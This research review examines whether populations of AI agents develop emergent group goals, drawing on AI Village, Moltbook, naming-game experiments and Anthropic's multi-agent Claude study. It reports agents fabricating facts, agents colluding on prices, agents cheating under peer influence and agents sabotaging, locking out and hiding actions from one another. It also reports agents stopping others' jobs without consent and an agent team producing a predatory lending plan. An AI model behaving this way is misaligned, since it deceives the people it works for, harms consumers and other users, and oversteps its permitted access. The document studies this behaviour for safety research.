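### One agent or the whole Village

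The organisers have also given some Village goals to a single agent. Tekofsky reports that in these few experiments the single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. This fits the research on teams with a fixed budget, where extra agents often failed to help. It is more striking here because each additional Village agent brings its own computer and running time. According to Tekofsky, one reason is that weaker agents sometimes derail stronger ones, as o3 did with its list.

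The comparison measures success at assigned goals. A group could sell T-shirts no better than one agent and still steer towards something nobody assigned, so the finding does not rule out an emergent goal. But it does suggest that the group added little that would be useful for any goal.

Newer models changed the Village considerably. GPT-5.2 did not share o3's habit of abandoning goals to work on spreadsheets, and it did not make up a phone or a budget as o3 had. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that had led Gemini 2.5 Pro to give up. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Sonnet 3.7, playing 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8 in the same tournament.

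Better agents did not always get better results. In 2026, agents repeated the charity fundraiser and raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes this mainly to a smaller human audience, since viewers had been the main donors and could no longer join the chat. The agents mostly advertised to other AIs. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

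### What one history can show

In late 2025, Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address. This count is a lower limit on false claims, because most of those the organisers had noticed, including the ones about Heifer, came with no stated intention. A summary may also leave out an intention that was in the full reasoning.

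No comparable search for group aims has appeared. In August 2026, the organisers compared the Village with OpenAI's July incident and wrote that many agents had drifted from their goals over time. They had not seen agents leave a stated goal to pursue instrumental goals for the collective, meaning aims, such as gaining resources, that would help the group achieve other things. They added that they might find this on further inspection of the data. They have more transcripts than they can read, so they have opened the data to outside researchers. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying it.

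Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often or why. The list of 93 contacts shows that agents from three companies can fail to catch such a simple falsehood, but we can't tell from it how often other groups would make the same mistake. One clear emergent goal in the Village would have shown that such goals are possible, whereas finding none in a partly read record shows much less.

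The number of agents can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 27 agents in August 2026 read the same chat and reacted to one another, so they were not 27 independent trials. Each model also has only one memory history. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come to blame its computer for its own misclicks, or whether a few early errors in its notes led it to do so. Running several copies of the Village from the same starting point would help answer this.

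The organisers also influence how the group develops. They retired o3 after it had spread false information for months, and in August 2026 they asked every agent to check whether its work served its goal. Such interventions may stop a shared project before anyone can tell whether it would have lasted.

Nobody trains or selects the agents based on how well they do in the Village. The organisers suspect this is why impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty, have not driven agents to desperate measures. If so, the Village's mostly harmless record is a poor guide to how groups behave under pressure to score well.

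The Village's episodes are mainly evidence of contagion, but they also show correlated behaviour among models from the same company and a good deal of miscoordination. None of them is clear evidence of an emergent goal.

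## Open agent populations: Moltbook and experiments on shared conventions

Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, opened in late January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. For most of them, nobody knew which model ran the agent or what instructions it had been given, whereas the AI Village's organisers know both for each of their agents. Some of the posts on Moltbook seemed to show a population forming aims of its own.

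The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its "heartbeat", a timer that regularly wakes the agent. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner sets the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md.

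One early post on Moltbook announced Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans: "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Other posts declared humanity obsolete or discussed a private language that people would not understand. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

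### Who was posting

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) lists several early reasons for doubt. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Some of the most popular screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

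Li then tried to separate autonomous posts from those that people had prompted, using the timing of 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may prompt one at any moment. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation of the intervals between posts) / (mean interval).

Suppose an agent's posts come 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.18. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of 1.3. Li counted authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced.

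Li also checked who first posted on each of six widely reported themes, and how common each theme was before and after a security breach closed the site at the start of February.

| Theme | Timing of first author's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
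| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" (agents on their owners) | Unclear | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclear | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that people were behind the first four themes and that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but the evidence is weaker than these conclusions suggest. So few authors posted regularly that four picked at random would include no regular poster about half the time. The declines are also ambiguous, because "my human" fell more than Crustafarianism did, even though Li traces that phrase to Moltbook's own suggestions for posts rather than to people prompting their agents. Li also had no posts of known origin to check the method against.

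A change in the timer could also make an agent look human-influenced when it wasn't. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook shortened the interval between heartbeats from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, midway through the period Li studied. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, for five days on each schedule, would have a coefficient of about 1.2 and count as human-influenced. The change can't explain all the irregular posting, since even fewer authors (9.2%) posted regularly in the days before the shutdown.

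So it remains unknown who was behind the famous posts, and that alone undermines the claim that the agents' aims were emergent. If a person told an agent to found a church, the church was that person's idea. Readers can't tell from the post whether this happened, because a model can write much the same announcement with or without such a request. An owner could also have influenced the post without prompting it directly, since *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners' files specify what an agent believes, which topics it discusses and how it posts.

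One hidden operator can also run many accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial collection, almost all of them on a single day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests one person running a script. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, concluded that the site as a whole had no bot farms, because they found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents, nearly all with just one agent each. But 71% of those X accounts had no picture or biography, so one person could have opened many of them.

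*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studies how Moltbook accounts wrote about identity, but it acknowledges that it did not check whether all the accounts were non-human.

### Many posts, little influence

A population can hardly develop a shared aim if its members do not affect one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for such effects on Moltbook, assuming that only agents posted. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular 30%, and found that the agent's next ten posts did not move closer in meaning to the popular ones. The results looked almost the same when they shuffled the popularity scores at random.

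The same researchers compared each agent's posts from before and after it commented on another agent's post. On average, the agent's later posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. These tests cover the meaning and wording of posts, so they could miss an agent that changed its actions, or a small circle of agents that influenced one another.

The agents also rarely held conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

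Moltbook's instruction files had more effect. Agents ignored a suggestion to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist, and daily posts fell by 48% when the site redesigned the checklist around 1 March. Other things changed at the site in the same weeks, so these comparisons can't isolate the checklist's effect. Still, thousands of agents changing their behaviour together may look like a collective decision when it is only correlated behaviour, caused by downloading the same file.

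Owners' personality files also affect how agents behave. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. Among agents with the same model but different personality files, the average length of an agent's posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words. When the model varied instead, the range was 92 to 216 words. Each configuration had only one agent, and the prompt reminded the personality agents to follow their files, so the exact figures mean little.

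Outside Moltbook, agents can influence one another. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams and randomly varied what one peer said. Agents cheated more often when the peer admitted cheating and less often when it honestly reported the problem, and the second effect was larger. Among cheating agents built on DeepSeek's model, 35.6% called cheating normal after a peer had said so, compared with 2.1% otherwise. The peer had little effect on agents that had already written the expected answer into their code. The lack of influence on Moltbook may therefore come from how the site works rather than from a general property of language models.

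### A convention that nobody chose

In a laboratory, researchers can control every message. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of agents, usually 24 built on the same model, play a naming game.

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters, which it sees in a random order.
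3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five interactions, including its partners' choices.

Each agent is prompted to maximise its own points, and the prompt does not mention a group. Even so, groups built on each of the four models tested settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents.

A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this happens. After a match, agents built on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, they switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. If one letter becomes slightly more common by chance, it therefore produces more matches, and more agents adopt it until all of them use it.

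Some letters won far more often than they would have by luck alone. Agents with no memory of earlier interactions had no significant preference between Q and M, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. As M spread, more agents succeeded with it, and its advantage grew.

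The group thus had a bias that its members did not show when tested alone with an empty memory. But when the researchers measured how a single agent responds to particular histories, they found that each member already had the disposition behind the bias.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can also amplify or override a preference that individual agents do have. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a later result of this work: above a certain group size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000 simulated ones, depending on the model and the pair of words.

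### How a minority overturns it

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable a convention is by starting with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter. They then added committed agents that always used the other letter. Ordinary agents that met them lost points, and some switched. Each switch made the other letter more common. When the share of committed agents was above a critical level, the whole group switched.

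In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% is needed to overturn a group's convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%. The 2% case was a group of 48, so one committed agent was enough. A letter that tended to win when groups started fresh was harder to displace. Groups built on Llama 3.1 that started in full agreement on the weaker letter abandoned it even without any committed agents.

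Some agents also have more influence than others over which convention a group adopts. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that in groups that mixed models, the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models stuck more firmly to whichever choice was most common in their memory.

### Were the agents repeating what they had read?

Social scientists have published many papers on such games, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may simply reproduce findings from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it.

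The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Every model they asked answered that it was playing with one partner. If agents had kept using their first successful letter, as the models recommended for two players, different pairs would have settled on different letters. Agents following a script for keeping a convention also would not have given in to a minority. The reply makes it hard to attribute the group's agreement to memory alone, though familiarity with such games may still help agents coordinate.

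Agreement can also mislead when agents already share preferences. In a replication, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran twelve open models through several social experiments. In the naming game, all agents at first saw the names in the same order, and shared preferences among the names accounted for much of the agreement. When each agent got its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for every choice, so their groups could not rely on a common order.

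The formation of conventions was the only finding in the benchmark that held up under such changes. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, are optimistic about studying emergence in groups of agents, but they too require that a result survive changes to incidental details of the set-up. Moltbook's first week can't be tested this way because it can't be rerun.

### A group habit without a group goal

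Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether a group has a norm. The group's members must become more alike in some respect, the change must depend on their power to reward or punish one another, and similar groups must be able to settle on different outcomes. The naming-game convention passes all three, but the last only weakly, because groups settle on some letters so often. The convention is a real property of the group, and no agent chose it for the others.

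A group can have such a property without pursuing it. Anagnou and Salge describe trading firms that compete to react to prices first. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Competition alone drives this race, but ever-faster trading is not a goal of the market. Each firm wants profit, and the race would end if exchanges processed orders in batches.

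The letter M plays a similar role in the naming game. Agents use it to score points, which is the aim the researchers gave them. An important sign in the checklist for goal-directed groups is finding new means when something blocks the old ones. The agents could not do this because choosing a letter was their only move. A better test would let them choose partners or send messages, to see whether they would avoid the committed agents to protect M even if they lost points by doing so.

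Two results look a little like steering, but how each agent responds to its own memory is enough to predict both, so a group goal would add nothing to the explanation. In the 67% case, ordinary agents apparently kept their letter even when most of the group used the other one and switching would have earned a higher reward. Groups built on Llama 3.1 ended up with the stronger letter even when they started from full agreement on the weaker one. A ball also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from either side, though it has no goal and does not look for a way around an obstacle.

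The naming games support the explanation that a habit spread from agent to agent as they carried out an assigned goal. The established facts about Moltbook point to correlated behaviour and aims that people assigned. Its most famous posts cannot be used as evidence of an emergent goal because nobody knows who was behind them.

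## Anthropic's controlled experiments with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's August 2026 study of groups of Claude agents, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, put the same agents into the same situation many times, which is not possible on an open site such as Moltbook. Most groups were copies of a single model. The groups looked for software bugs, built games, set prices, pooled evidence and, in the harshest test, worked on assignments that could not all succeed.

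The study describes the experiments only briefly. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on it, points out that Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code, and tested no other company's models.

### Looking for bugs together and apart

In the bug search, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The agents could talk on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code without communicating.

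With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability and the independent agents about 310,000, but the group could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories. About half of the group's finds were outside those directories. If those are excluded, the group's figure doubles to roughly 200,000, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' 310,000.

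The remaining difference favours the group, but the independent agents found so few vulnerabilities that this difference could be due to chance. The calculation also includes tokens that the group spent outside the core directories, so it may understate how efficiently the group searched inside them.

The group found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, probably because it looked wherever vulnerabilities seemed easiest to find. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, although they had all started with the same prompt. Nobody assigned them these roles, but the roles served a goal that Anthropic had set.

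The comparison can't show how much the forum helped, because the group also had more freedom to choose where to search. Giving 45 agents the same freedom but no forum would separate the two effects. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many simultaneous actions leave defenders less time to respond.

### Up to eighty agents build a game

Programmers working on one product can't ignore one another's mistakes the way agents looking for bugs mostly can. Anthropic therefore had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. The games were all bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players.

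The researchers tracked how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged into the main version. They also measured code sharing, which is high if an agent mostly makes small contributions to files that others wrote, and zero if it works only on its own files.

In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

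Anthropic also varied how the agents were organised. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, such as programming and play-testing, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, the chief executive was only a role in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control budgets.

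Lack of power may be only part of the explanation. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave 4 to 16 researchers an agent each, with a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. Adding a lead agent helped at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. The leads were clearly instructed to get the most value from the budget. A chief executive has no such simple measure for a fantasy game, so leadership may help mainly when the leader can rank the work.

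### Eighteen agents, one branch name

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". Similarly, when Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

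Acting alike can also harm the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the others, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected together, which lowered everyone's score. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

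Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, and copies of one model tend to find the same way to do that. The resulting flood served no common purpose, because it blocked nearly everyone. Someone who saw only the system's log might still reasonably suspect an organised attack, since many machines used the same method against the same target.

### Similar agents or a common purpose?

To recognise a common purpose, we need to know how similarly the agents would act without one. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 16 language models and 301 people. Respondents answered open questions such as "name any city in the world" without any contact with each other, and the researchers counted how often two of them gave the same answer. Some respondents had no reason to match, some were rewarded for matching, and others were rewarded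 for differing.

| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the other respondent | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the other respondent | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Copies gave the same answer in 58% of cases without any reward for matching, and rewarding them for it added only 14 percentage points. They still gave the same answer in 27% of cases when matching lost them the reward, although their written reasoning often included the right strategy of choosing something obscure. This agreement is a by-product of the copies' similarity, since a group with a common purpose should drop a shared behaviour that defeats that purpose.

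Three changes to an experiment can help distinguish similar agents from agents that coordinate.

| Change | If the agents are only similar | If they coordinate through contact |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the agents | They still act alike | The pattern breaks down |
| Use different models | They act less alike | The pattern can survive if the models understand one another |
| Vary their contexts | They act less alike | The pattern can survive if the agents can still exchange information |

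The clearest result comes from comparing agents that could not communicate with each other, which Anthropic's writing workshop happened to allow. Agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in one run could not have copied the title from another run, and the prompt did not suggest a subject. The shared model and situation are enough to explain the match.

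Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, demonstrated the effect of varying contexts. They put four copies of a model in a group, and each copy decided without communicating whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if about a third took part, since its loss was

(*f* − 1/3)²,

where *f* is the fraction that took part. The prompt also contained a long random identifier that was irrelevant to the task. When each agent had its own identifier, losses were close to those of independent random choices. When all four had the same one, groups built on GPT-6 Sol were unanimous 91% of the time and groups built on Gemini 3.8 Flash 88% of the time, compared with 19% and 22% expected by chance.

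The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the range. This explains how agents without any contact could act in unison. It also hurt the group, which lost about 0.2 on average but would have lost 0.11 if nobody had taken part.

Contexts can look varied and still share the detail that causes a behavior. When Ezaki and colleagues used identifiers created in the same millisecond, the identifiers all differed but began with the same digits, and over 90% of agents took part. A researcher who varied only the rest of the identifier would have missed the cause.

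Mixing different models in a group can give misleading evidence about whether agents are coordinating. Different models may act alike without coordinating, so a pattern can persist in a mixed group. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models followed such similar rules that they made the same choice more than 90% of the time on a set of test identifiers. Mixing models can also disrupt real coordination. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites experiments by Hayler and colleagues in which frontier agents coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. A pattern that disappears in a mixed group may therefore have come from coordination or only from similarity between the original agents.

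### Agreeing on prices

In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same product at the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched prices to the penny using a public list of offers. Each agent could still see and respond to the others' prices, so they were not fully separated. Equal prices could also come from ordinary competition, in which every seller copies the cheapest. To tell coordination from competition, we would need to know how far above the wholesale price the sellers settled, which Anthropic does not report.

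Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether such pricing depends on sellers being copies. Four sellers, built on small models from four companies, set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Lee measured collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the sellers earn what full competition would give them, and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner would. Markets with four copies of Claude reached 0.79, Gemini 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.24. The GPT sellers gained nothing, because they raised prices beyond the most profitable level.

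Mixed markets were, on average, no less collusive than markets of copies. Only the market with one seller from each company scored significantly lower. High prices are therefore not just an effect of using the same model, and the cartels between different models in Vending-Bench Arena also suggest this. But the mixed sellers did not act as a single owner would. Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more than Gemini. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five.

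Differences in the sellers' instructions and information can affect prices more than differences in their models. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two agents told to value long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent was told to care only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the increase almost unchanged, at 21%.

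These results are consistent with each agent pursuing its assigned profit goal and taking account of its rivals. In Keppo's experiment, changing a single seller's instructions more than halved the price increase. If the pair had a goal independent of those instructions, we would expect the change to have a smaller effect.

### Evidence that stays with one member

A single agent can use everything it knows, so a group that acted like one should be able to combine its members' knowledge. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, which come from social psychology. Suppose four agents must choose between two houses. All four know the first is cheaper and larger, but only one knows its foundations are failing. The group will choose correctly only if that agent mentions the foundations and the others give the fact enough weight.

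Each group of four agents discussed a choice of this kind and then voted. In groups built on Mythos 5, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 discussions. In groups built on the other models, a majority did so in 17% to 36%. Random voting would have given the better option a majority, at least three of the four votes, 31% of the time, so the groups built on other models did little better than chance or did worse. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

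Human groups have the same difficulty. According to *Consilience* (2026), a review of many experiments found that they spent more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member held. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) also reports consistent failures on tasks where information is split among agents, and offers 65 such tasks as a benchmark.

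Agents may fail to act on the relevant facts even after sharing them. In one experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, each patient of a fully booked clinic had an agent, and urgent patients needed an appointment that day. When a patient's details were spread over several calls, Opus 5 agents failed to get some urgent patients a same-day appointment. In 57% of these failures, the agent handling the booking had every relevant fact by its last action. Telling agents to book urgent patients that day, and to act on what they heard, largely solved the problem.

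Anthropic also tested the opposite error, trusting a bad source. One agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent was not warned about the lies, but it could notice when reports contradicted one another. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Making agents more sceptical would not fix both problems, because a sceptical group might ignore the one member who knows about the foundations.

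The hidden-profile groups fail the one-agent test from the theory of collective agency. An observer who treated the four members as one agent holding all their facts would expect the right choice almost every time, but with most of the Claude models, the groups usually did not make that choice.

### Three incompatible assignments

The last experiment was based on behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each worked from its own machine, the program ran on a fourth, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time.

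With every model, the agents soon concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work, lock one another out and disguise what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four categories.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All three agreed on a way to end the conflict |
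| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done, so a truce did not always mean that the agents had shown restraint. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

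In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity", and admitted that it had not.

These conflicts are good evidence of goals, but the goals belonged to the individual agents. When something blocked an agent's migration, the agent often found another way to continue, which is one sign of goal-directed behaviour. The three agents together did not steer towards any single outcome. They fought for hours because they pursued their assigned goals too strongly, and much of their work went into undoing one another's changes. A group with a goal of its own would have had little reason to fight itself this way.

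The researchers gave the agents contradictory orders and the system privileges they used against one another. So the experiment shows how such a conflict can develop, but not how often one would arise in normal use. Milder conflicts can arise without contradictory orders. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a computing budget, those built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank another agent's jobs without its consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average. On the same task, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did.

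Some of the Mythos 5 truces look more like group decisions. The agents agreed to test the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. Nobody had assigned this contest, and the losing agents gave up their own tasks to accept the result, so two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. Accepting a loss for a shared outcome is another sign of a system-level goal.

Individual motives can explain the contest too. The Rust agent expected to win and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that favoured it. The others may have accepted because a contest was better than a conflict nobody could win, or because their training disposed them to respect a fair procedure. Anthropic could have tested whether the agreement had become an aim of the group by replacing a losing agent with a new copy given only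 the original instructions, then watching whether the others tried to enforce the result.

The study mainly supports the explanation that the agents carried out assigned goals. The duplicated choices also show correlated behaviour, and the game-building and hidden-profile tasks show miscoordination. The speed contests come closest to showing an emergent goal, but the agents' separate motives explain them at least as well.

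## Simulated companies compared with single agents

Anthropic's experiments with Claude groups mostly compared groups with each other, so they leave open whether an organisation of agents behaves worse than a single agent running on the same model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve jobs to single agents and to simulated companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, the companies on average did better at business and worse at ethics than the single agents.

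### Twelve jobs with a temptation

In ten of the jobs, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan. Managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who search the web exchange emails, and a communication director writes the proposal. The researchers based each job on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, the client is a bank that wants to earn more from its loans. The related conduct is charging minority borrowers more, and the lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims that it had done so.

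Software teams did the other two jobs. In each team, a project manager splits up the work and coders approve one another's changes. One team wrote a program to pick the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false articles tended to be more popular. The other wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, given that treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

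Seven language models graded each business plan from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from the constitution, the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, so a low ethics score means the plan departed from those principles. For the software jobs, the researchers ran the programs and counted views, costs, false articles and missed sepsis cases. They ran each consultancy job 15 times and each software job 50 times.

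The single consultant got the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion between colleagues before writing, which made the comparison fairer. The business scores are still partly circular, because plans lost points under the rubric for replacing the client's problem with a more ethical one.

### A loan plan and a news feed

In the loan job, the bank says that its most profitable customers are often lower-income households and minority communities, who extend their loans, refinance them and pay late fees. It wants 25% more profit within 18 months and a strategy it can defend against accusations of predatory lending.

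A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed clear fees and financial education instead. Its plan scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A company of Opus 4.1 agents planned to look for customers in zip codes where households earn less than $45,000, sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and offer new refinancing to anyone likely to repay early. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but these only led the company to add a step for preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. That plan scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this job, while companies averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

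The company's worse result in one run of the news job has a different cause. The single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

while the company's program used

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence in that score.

Suppose a false article has an engagement of 0.8 and a misinformation risk of 0.9, and a true one has 0.5 and 0.1. The single agent's formula ranks the true article higher, with 0.47 against 0.30. With a confidence of 0.9 for both, the company's formula ranks the false article higher, with 0.90 against 0.34. The company's actual selection was 88% false articles and got 4.1 million views, while the single agent's was 20% false and got 2.7 million.

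Yet the company's documentation listed minimising misinformation as a goal. Shen and colleagues explain that different agents wrote the documentation and the ranking code, and could not see each other's work. But the coders shared a code base, so a careful reviewer could probably have found the contradiction.

The company's formula also leaves out views. It would suit a list of suspicious articles for a moderator to check, and it drew more readers only because false articles were popular in this collection. A group trying to get views would have ranked articles by expected views. So this run looks like a mistake that happened to increase views, whereas the loan plan did put profit first.

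### How large the gap is, and for which models

Across the ten consultancy jobs, single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than companies did. Some of this gap arises because single agents refused more often, and refusals get top marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap is still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which system had written them also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each plan, and the raters were not ethicists.

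The researchers then repeated the jobs with Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the company's average score minus the single agent's, with both scored from 0 to 1.

| Job | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News feed | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

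Changing the model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy and sepsis jobs, so working in a group does not always produce a gap of the same size. In the news job, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

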